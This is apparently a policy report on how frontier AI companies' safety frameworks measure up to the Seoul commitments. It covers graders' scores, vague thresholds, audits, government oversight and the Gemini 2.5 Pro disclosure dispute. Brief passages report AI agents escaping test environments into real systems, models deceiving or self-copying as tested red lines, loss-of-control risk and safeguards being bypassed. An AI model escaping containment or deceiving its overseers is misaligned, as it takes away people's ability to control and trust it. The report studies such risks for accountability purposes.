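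METR can count a company as covering a subject even if the company says very little about it. It lists xAI among the eleven companies that cover security for model weights, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% on the subject because the company wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, which spends nearly three pages on its security and names the encryption standards it uses, scored 74%.

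For models at the most dangerous level in its framework, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The pledge lets companies weigh commercial interests only when deciding what to disclose, and it has no commercial exception to the duty to keep risks below the thresholds.

The frameworks also differ in how they word the pause. G42's requires the company to pause work on a model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security, and Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are material and unjustifiable. SaferAI gave xAI 50% on its criterion for halting development, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and gave G42 and Microsoft 25% or less. METR did not count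 xAI's framework as having conditions for halting development. METR's reading is closer to the pledge, since "may" doesn't commit xAI to shutting anything down.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* differs from the pledge in a subtler way. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But the framework also lets the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, make the final decision and accept any residual risk. This general power is broader than the pledge allows. Under the pledge, a company may judge its own residual risk, but it may proceed only if it concludes that the risk would stay below the threshold.

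These are the clauses as they stood in 2025, and several companies have since loosened them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Improvement and outside involvement: commitments V and VIII

Under Commitment V, companies promised to keep improving how they carry out the first four commitments. According to the full text in AGORA, they should also have processes to monitor whether safeguards are adequate and to find more when needed. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on such monitoring, at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

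The companies also promised to identify risks, but every framework is weak on this. Nine companies scored 0% for looking beyond the risks they already know about, and no company scored above 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar areas, usually drawn from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Researchers already have methods for open-ended testing, in which testers probe a model without deciding beforehand what they expect to find. Anthropic described this kind of testing in 2022, but no framework commits its company to using it to search for new kinds of risk.

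SaferAI also gave very low scores for safeguards against loss of control, in which a model escapes or undermines its developer's oversight. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI describes how a safe model would behave but not how to make a model behave that way, and Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches". These passages offer very little as safeguards under commitment III, but they do more to meet commitment V, in which the companies promised only to keep investing in better methods.

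Commitment VIII should be the easiest to keep, since a company need only explain what role outsiders play, if any. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but that includes internal oversight, which is separate from the role of outsiders. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on letting third parties repeat the stress tests of their safeguards. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The frameworks cover audits more fully, but those relate to the question of who checks the companies. A company might also explain the role of outsiders in a model card, so a gap in its framework is only partial evidence that it has broken this commitment.

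### Can anyone tell when a company crosses its threshold?

The pledge ends by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. An assessor therefore has to know what to measure, what to compare it with and how large a result counts as a breach.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement comes close to providing all of this. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it causes a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. A new generation every six weeks would not meet the threshold, because progress would be only a little over three times as fast as in 2024.

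Assessing this would still be difficult because people can disagree about what counts as a generation, and an assessor would have to separate the model's contribution from that of extra chips or staff. Most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records.

The threshold can also be slow to register a speed-up. Four months at five times the 2024 pace would yield about twenty months' worth of progress before anyone could confirm that the speed-up had lasted. OpenAI acknowledges this delay by calling the sustained speed-up a lagging indicator and pairing it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Either is enough to cross the threshold, and the leading indicator would give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define it numerically.

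"Meaningful uplift" is harder to assess. One of Microsoft's thresholds for weapons is a model that gives meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. This specifies the person and the task, so a researcher could design a trial with a harmless substitute task and compare people who used the model with people who did not. If 30% succeeded with the model and 20% without it, the trial would have measured an uplift of ten percentage points, but nobody could tell from Microsoft's wording whether that was meaningful.

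Such trials are feasible, since Anthropic used them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR. But the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that no company had run one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Without a trial, a company has to infer uplift from a model's answers to test questions and from expert opinion, which makes the vague word matter even more.

Stating the baseline helps somewhat. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as technology improves. Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline rises over time. Magic went further and specified an amount for one of its cyber thresholds, which a model meets if it cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws unknown to defenders) by at least a factor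 of ten. That cost would be difficult to estimate, but people who disagreed about it would at least be estimating the same quantity.

Meta's 2025 threshold combined precise scenarios with a condition that made them hard to apply. In one scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. An assessor could test for that ability, but a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario. The assessor would therefore also have to know what every other available model and tool could do. A model might fall short of the threshold only because another company had already built an equally dangerous one.

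Even if a model appeared to cross the threshold, Meta might later decide that it had not. The company promised to pause development while it investigated whether other barriers stood between the model and a catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again. That may be a reasonable way to learn about a risk, but an outsider could struggle to tell whether the company had ever breached the threshold.

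A threshold can be measurable and still be lenient or hard for outsiders to check. xAI has the most measurable criteria of any company. One requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SaferAI found no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse in any framework, which seems a little hard on xAI, since this criterion is very close to one. But xAI developed the test internally with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, so outsiders can't easily repeat it. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. That limit is easy to understand, but a model that lied 49% of the time would meet it.

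Some researchers recommend that companies start with the risk. A company would first decide how much additional risk is acceptable, such as how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. It would then work out which capabilities would exceed that limit and test for those, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. No framework yet takes this approach, which would let readers see why each threshold was set where it was.

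OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that threshold is to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The wording does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

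OpenAI acted before settling those questions. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of the model's autonomous work, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It announced the decision the next day. Vague wording does less harm when a company treats doubt as a reason to act, but the pledge does not require this. The announcement contained no test results, so outsiders had to accept the company's judgement. However, OpenAI said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

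### Is the science too immature for firmer promises?

Companies have a serious defence of their vague wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, describes setting thresholds as challenging because AI is complex and changes quickly, and understanding of its risks is still at an early stage. Microsoft makes the same case in its own framework, saying that qualitative thresholds give it important flexibility across different models and settings. A number chosen too early could be worse than none, because it might direct attention to whatever is easiest to measure or hold a company to a limit that later evidence shows to be wrong. The pledge includes an update clause for this reason.

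SaferAI's data allow a rough test of the defence that the science is immature. SaferAI took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them. An imaginary company that matched the best existing practice everywhere would score 54%, three times the median. If immature science explained most of the low scores, the best practice should also be poor, and in some areas it is.

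| Group of criteria | Median score | Best practice combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

The defence is most convincing for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Even the best practices combined score only 39% in this area, and SaferAI suggests that the methods companies would need may not exist yet. The defence is least convincing for governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and named risk owners, and some AI companies have copied them. G42 has a dedicated risk committee of senior managers, and Microsoft delegates responsibility for risks to named senior roles. Other companies could do the same without any scientific advance, and they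 all promised to assign roles and responsibilities under commitment VI.

The imaginary company is in some respects an unfair standard. No real company has followed all these practices at once, and what suits a cloud provider may not suit a small laboratory. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company far from the frontier risks little by making an ambitious promise, because it doesn't expect to have to keep it soon. But on the other 49 criteria, at least one of the five has the top score, so the leading developers could improve a good deal by copying each other.

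Some of the omissions also have little to do with science. A company can describe how it chose a threshold, and whom it asked, even if it is unsure the threshold is right. The pledge calls for that explanation, which is more useful while the science is young because it lets other people examine the reasoning.

Companies sometimes respond to the criticism. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its threshold definitions, though SaferAI judged the new wording less precise than the old. SaferAI had also marked the company down for having only one level in most areas, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have several that trigger different responses. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another level in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels.

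Most of the twelve frameworks are adequate as working documents, in which a company records its current approach and revises it as it learns. Their vagueness makes them much less useful for holding a company to its commitments. SaferAI also concludes that current frameworks suit the first purpose better than the second. The Seoul signatories accepted both purposes when they reserved the right to change their approach and promised to demonstrate that they had developed their models responsibly.

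### Why graders rank the same companies differently

The Midas Project is the only grader that has marked companies against the pledge itself. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, from February 2025, grades the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, whether each company had carried them out. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

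The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. That is sensible advice, because the pledge doesn't say what counts as an adequate threshold or explanation. The grades also predate the new versions of their frameworks that OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind issued later in 2025.

Graders disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5% for safety overall.

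SaferAI attributes the difference to the evidence each grader uses. It counts only the commitments in a company's framework. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios and its monitoring of released models in more detail, while Google DeepMind's more often leaves decisions to the company's discretion. The other two graders also consider research and model cards, where Google DeepMind provides more evidence.

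That can't fully explain the Future of Life Institute's framework grades, because the four indicators behind them in its 2026 index have the same names as SaferAI's four groups. The procedures differ, though. SaferAI adds up scores from a fixed checklist, while the institute averages the grades of seven experts, who read the evidence and weigh the indicators as they see fit. An expert who thinks a framework is basically sound can give it a good grade despite its loose wording, whereas each "may" loses marks under SaferAI's checklist. SaferAI's one-point difference is also too small to mean much, since one step up or down on a single criterion can change a company's score on that criterion by 25 points.

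The graders agree on more than their rankings suggest. The three that assessed frameworks in detail all put Anthropic first or joint first and complained that thresholds were too vague. By July 2026 the institute's experts had raised Meta to a C- and lowered Google DeepMind to a C, leaving them almost as close as SaferAI had placed them. The experts praised Meta's work on threat scenarios, as SaferAI had, and criticised Google DeepMind for leaving unclear who has authority to decide.

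## Who checks whether the companies keep the pledge?

No one has the job of checking whether the signatories keep the pledge. Government institutes test some of the companies' models, a few companies have promised audits of their own procedures, and non-profit groups grade what the companies publish. Each checker sees part of a company's work, but the pledge gives none of them the right to demand proof that a company has followed its framework.

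Most of that proof would be internal records. Suppose a framework says the company will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and will add certain safeguards before releasing any model that crosses a threshold. A checker would need to know when the tests took place, what the results were, which safeguards were working on launch day, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The framework contains none of this because the company writes it in advance, though the company may give its own account of some of it in a model card.

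### What British ministers have said

British MPs have asked the government whether the signatories are complying. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister in the science department, answered three written questions in July 2025. In one, an MP asked what assessment the department had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's most advanced models. In her answer, *Google* (2025), Clark gave no assessment but wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was holding "ongoing discussions" with all major developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

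Another MP asked whether the department would hold talks with Google about its compliance, and Clark gave the same reply. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark repeated the main points when asked how the government was helping to ensure that every signatory honoured the pledge.

These discussions may involve much informal checking. An official who talks regularly to a developer might learn that a test is late or a safeguard is weak, and persuade the company to fix it. But nobody outside those conversations can tell from the answers whether this has happened. Clark also did not say what the government would do if a signatory broke its agreement.

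In a written answer in January 2025, the UK government said it would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, building on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul (UK Parliament, 2025). In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

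Several incidents in the summer of 2026 renewed the question. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, had got out of their test environments and reached real systems. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

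Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* what the government was doing about the incidents. The statement covered new spending, cybersecurity guidance and the work of the AI Security Institute, but did not mention the Seoul commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of the incidents, and both had promised in Seoul to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". A government monitoring the pledge would have had an obvious reason to ask whether they had done so. In a letter to a different committee chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

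### What the British institute can check

The AI Security Institute is the public body best equipped to check the pledge, but the government did not set it up for that purpose. Narayan's September statement gives it three tasks: to understand what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose, to work with developers on security and alignment before release, and to supply the government with independent evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (April 2026) similarly described the Institute's role as building an evidence base about risk.

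Testing a model is different from checking whether its developer kept its promises. The institute may find that a model can write dangerous malware, yet the developer may have complied by putting adequate safeguards in place. A developer may also break its promises by skipping every test in its framework, and the institute's results would still look reassuring if the model turned out to be harmless.

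A government minister told the House of Lords that the institute tests models "against clear red lines", including copying themselves without human help and deceiving people, according to Westminster Brief, which reproduces parliamentary debates. These tests don't necessarily show whether a company has kept its pledge, because a model could cross one of these lines without crossing one in its developer's framework.

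The institute's access to unreleased models has improved a great deal since the Seoul summit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers can fix these before release, which is useful even if nobody ever rules on compliance.

It is hard to know which companies cooperate. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, although the institute aims to publish results where it can. This secrecy may make companies more willing to hand over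 unreleased models, but outsiders may be unable to tell a company that refuses access from one whose results the institute has kept confidential.

The institute cannot block a release either. After Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a peer told the Lords that the institute had already found ways round the safeguards on that model and the related Mythos. The peer said some of these weaknesses could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

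Even if the peer's account is right, Anthropic did not necessarily break the pledge. Commitment IV lets the company decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is below its threshold, and a weakness in a safeguard doesn't by itself show that the risk is above it. An official checker would have asked for Anthropic's reasoning and compared it with the framework.

The committee's November report says the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Its list of ten gaps in British policy includes the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of any power to halt deployment. New powers would not fully solve the problem, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and the committee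 describes those companies as beyond Britain's jurisdictional reach.

The British institute's access to new models also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote to praise the institute, but concluded that it could no longer assume it would get early access.

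### The American and South Korean governments

The United States, home to eleven signatories, has the clearest claim to their unpublished information, but it too relies on their cooperation for early access to models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, an executive order issued about a week before the launch of Fable 5 lets the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner, on a "voluntary" basis. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. The opening speaker at a congressional hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press said the order also directs three departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' abilities in cyberattacks and defence.

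This arrangement could give American officials a good understanding of the models, but it would do little to help anyone else check the pledge. The public cannot use a classified measurement to tell whether a company has crossed its published threshold. In addition, the process described at the hearing is about cybersecurity, while most companies' frameworks also cover biological and chemical weapons.

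The American government can also stop a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under export-control rules within days of its launch, citing national security. The order was not a finding that Anthropic had broken the Seoul commitments, and the department could have issued it even if the commitments had never existed.

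South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would use a sharp increase in funding in 2026 to expand its testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Kim also said that institutes around the world were shifting from theoretical threats to security problems such as malicious use. With the extra money, the Korean institute can test more models, but the funding does not give it the right to see foreign companies' models.

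That limit became more pressing in 2026, when the United States restricted foreign access to Mythos. Kim told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that the restrictions had unsettled national institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before the United States took any similar action. Institutes could offset some of their individual weaknesses by sharing methods and findings, but they can't share results on a model that none of them has been able to examine.

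### Audits arranged by the companies

A company can see all of its own records, so it is in the best position to check whether it has followed its framework. In many industries, internal auditors do this work. They are employees but are independent of the teams they examine, and they usually report to the board. Commitment VI, which asks for internal accountability, could easily include internal audit.

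Most frameworks do not provide for internal auditors. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving them. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. SaferAI notes that in other high-risk industries these arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

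SaferAI scored only what the frameworks contain, so some of the seven companies may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention. But if a company hasn't promised an audit, it can drop the audit without telling anyone, and outsiders would not know to ask for the results.

Two frameworks have gone further by promising outside reviews. G42 promises annual external audits. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run a required test and that the right executive had approved the result, but would not assess whether the test was any good or the executive's conclusion was sensible.

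Even a procedural review would improve on what most signatories offer. Each company writes its own framework, so keeping the pledge depends in large part on following its own procedures, and an auditor can check that without settling any scientific dispute. Such a review could do little to check the pause commitment, because a reviewer who can't question the company's judgement of residual risk can confirm only that the company made one.

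Outside reviewers also need freedom to report what they find, because a company that can edit or block a report decides what the public learns from it. No framework promises that the company will not interfere with reviewers' findings. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up ways to audit its framework.

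Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to build a profession of reviewers in Britain. The AI Security Institute would help define the capabilities firms need to evaluate models for sensitive uses, such as national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that approves certifiers and laboratories, could then certify the firms that qualify. Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, would give them common tools. National institutes and independent evaluators in several countries already use it.

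The proposal was not written with the Seoul commitments in mind. A certified firm would know how to test a model, but it would still need a client willing to open its records. If the developer hires and pays the firm, it can also decide how much the firm sees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, which is currently security research.

### What outside graders can see

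Non-profit groups have done most of the public checking. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, is the broadest regular attempt. The July 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather model cards, research papers, test results and other public documents. They also send the companies a 34-question survey, which includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five companies replied to the latest survey.

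Seven experts then grade each company in each area, and the institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). It publishes the evidence but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or differed widely.

| Company | Signed in Seoul or later? | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey? |
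|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C (2.01) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | D | No |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
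| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

These grades are only partly about the pledge. The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators under information sharing; another is whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Other indicators cover users' privacy and military work, which the pledge doesn't mention. Z.ai and Alibaba received the same grade for safety frameworks, and neither had published one, although only Z.ai had promised to. That is fair as a measure of safety practice, since a missing framework is equally unhelpful in either case, but it makes the grade a poor guide to which companies have kept their promises.

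The index also leaves out thirteen of the twenty signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Midas Project's tracker covered the original sixteen but dates from February 2025, and AI Lab Watch is no longer maintained. Outside graders choose which companies to cover and when to stop, and the pledge does nothing to ensure that they continue.

The index's risk assessment grades depend on the tests companies carried out on their current flagship models, not on what they said they would do, so they come closer to checking conduct than a study of frameworks can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, and no other company did better than a D+. Readers can compare the index's findings with a company's framework to see whether any promised tests are missing.

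The evidence still comes largely from the companies. The institute reports finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the survey. xAI may have no such team, or it may have chosen not to describe one, and the institute cannot compel it to say. A developer can also raise its grade by disclosing more about work it was already doing, which is useful in itself because disclosure is one of the companies' promises.

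Some critics, with some reason, regard the institute as a party to the debate over AI rather than a neutral examiner. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, the institute's own call for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. Companies also get credit for answering its survey. The reviewers include Sneha Revanur, who leads a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

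The criticism applies more to some findings than others. A developer that thinks fears of superintelligence are exaggerated will do badly on existential safety, where no company received more than a D+, and a reader who shares that opinion will learn very little from the grade. But Mistral's lack of a published framework in June 2026 is a fact that doesn't depend on the assessor's views. The panel is also more varied than the criticism suggests. It includes Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who runs a government-linked safety institute in Beijing. Because the institute publishes its evidence, anyone who distrusts the grades can use the underlying documents instead.

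### What commitment VII would need to work as feedback

Outsiders could check whether companies keep the pledge more easily if companies disclosed the right information at the right time, but Commitment VII does not list what to disclose or set a date. Belfield (2025), in the University of Cambridge paper *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests eight kinds of information that companies could share before training a new frontier model, either with the public or only with trusted actors such as their home governments.

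| What the company would share | How a checker could use it | Main worry about publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Prepare tests in advance | Competitors could infer release dates |
| Total computation | Estimate how capable the model will be | Reveals costs |
| Description of the training data | Look for biological data that could give the model dangerous abilities | Reveals a commercial advantage |
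| Expected capabilities and closeness to a threshold | Compare the forecast with the finished model | Reveals likely performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner and power supply of the data centre | Establish who is responsible, and that no training run is secret | Could help an attacker |
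| Security measures | Judge how hard the model would be to steal | Could help an attacker |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Check afterwards whether the testers got what they were promised | Very little |

The list is useful because outsiders can compare its items with one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation and data used to train a model and how well it performs. If a company's figures for training time, computation and data fit its forecast of the model's abilities, an outsider has more reason to believe all four. If they don't fit, the outsider knows to ask the company about the mismatch.

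Suppose a company says it will train a model for 90 days in a data centre that can sustain 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the data centre can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company forecasts a total of 3 × 10²⁵, it plans to use only a tenth of that capacity. There may be an innocent reason, such as other projects sharing the machines, or the model may be larger than the company has disclosed. A forecast of 3 × 10²⁷ would be impossible, and the company would have to correct one of its figures.

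The item about testers is easier to check. If a company announces before training that an outside group will have eight weeks with the finished model, and the model card later reports five days, anyone can see the difference. Belfield expects companies to raise few commercial objections to this disclosure because they often name their testers after training anyway. It is probably the easiest improvement on the list to make, and it would also make commitment VIII, on the role of outsiders, more concrete.

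Belfield argues that this would be little burden to companies, because they must already know when, where and how they will train a model, and writing it down would cost very little compared with the training. Worries about security and trade secrets are more serious, so Belfield suggests telling different audiences different amounts. For example, a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government exactly what that security consists of. Belfield does not settle how to weigh commercial harm against public benefit for dates, computation and data. The pledge leaves that judgment to the companies, so a signatory could accept the whole argument and still publish almost nothing.

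Nearly all the figures would come from the company itself, so matching figures would not prove that it was telling the truth. Outsiders could check a few. Satellite images can show the gas turbines or power lines that supply a large data centre, and the biggest centres are becoming hard to hide, but the images cannot show whether a company has tested a model properly or set its threshold sensibly.

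A checker also can't learn from disclosures made before training that a finished model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI promise to notify the authorities whenever a model crosses one of its thresholds. OpenAI announced its decision about Astra within a day, but the Seoul text doesn't require signatories to make such announcements, and a company that kept quiet could argue that it was protecting sensitive information.

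## What has happened when a company was accused of breaking the pledge?

The two best-documented accusations concern Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's handling of its framework and its Grok models. Both companies attracted bad publicity and later disclosed more about their models. There is no public record of a government ruling on either accusation or penalising either company.

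### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, Google promised to assess its frontier models before deploying them (commitment I), to be open about how it does so (VII), and to explain what part outsiders play (VIII). It also affirmed the preamble's best practices, which include reporting publicly on what a model can do.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it claimed the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME magazine.

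The first accusation came on 9 April 2025, when the Fortune journalists Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently gone back on promises made in Seoul and elsewhere. A week earlier, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", and that Google would gather feedback first and publish a card at the full launch.

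The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In a fuller technical report published in late June, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google concluded that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels, the thresholds in its framework. If that is right, the pause commitment never applied, and the dispute is about disclosure.

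PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in the summer. On 29 August its British branch released an open letter to the company's chief executive, signed by 60 parliamentarians. The list has since grown to 63 and includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of a "troubling breach of trust". It demands that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each model which governments and outside groups test it, and when.

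Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among its outside testers. But it acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but TIME's account and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date it to February.

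### Did Google break its word?

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign's background document, alleges that Google broke the spirit of commitment I by publishing its first safety report weeks after the release and leaving out external testing. It also alleges that Google explicitly broke commitment VIII by not stating whether governments took part, even when reporters asked.

The case against Google under commitment I is weak. Google had to assess the model before deploying it, and says it did. The commitment does not require publication, and companies need to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", a qualification that the letter repeats. The text also gives the British institute no special claim to early access, because Google's home government is the American one. Still, the main reason to have outsiders test a model is to inform the decision to release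 it, and tests that begin after the release cannot do that.

The preamble and commitment VII cover disclosure, but neither sets a deadline. Google can say that it kept both promises because it reported on the model in April and more fully in June. Critics can reply that the preamble commits signatories to current best practice, and that OpenAI usually published a safety report on launch day. But OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, also came 22 days late, which weakens the critics' argument.

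Google's "experimental" label was a poor excuse for not publishing a model card, because a model that hundreds of millions of people can use for free has been deployed in any ordinary sense of the word. The pledge doesn't define deployment, so it was possible to argue that no card was due until the full launch.

Critics have the strongest case under commitment VIII. From March to August, Google did not identify its outside testers in its reports on the model, and it did not answer direct questions about governments. This commitment has no deadline either, so Google could claim to have met it by answering TIME, but an explanation five months after release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a new model.

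Some of the criticism went too far. The letter calls the model card "minimal" but mentions neither the 17-page document nor the June report. The complaint also fits an older promise better than anything in the Seoul text. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, cited that promise and a later G7 code of conduct when he criticised the companies in Fortune, not the Seoul commitments.

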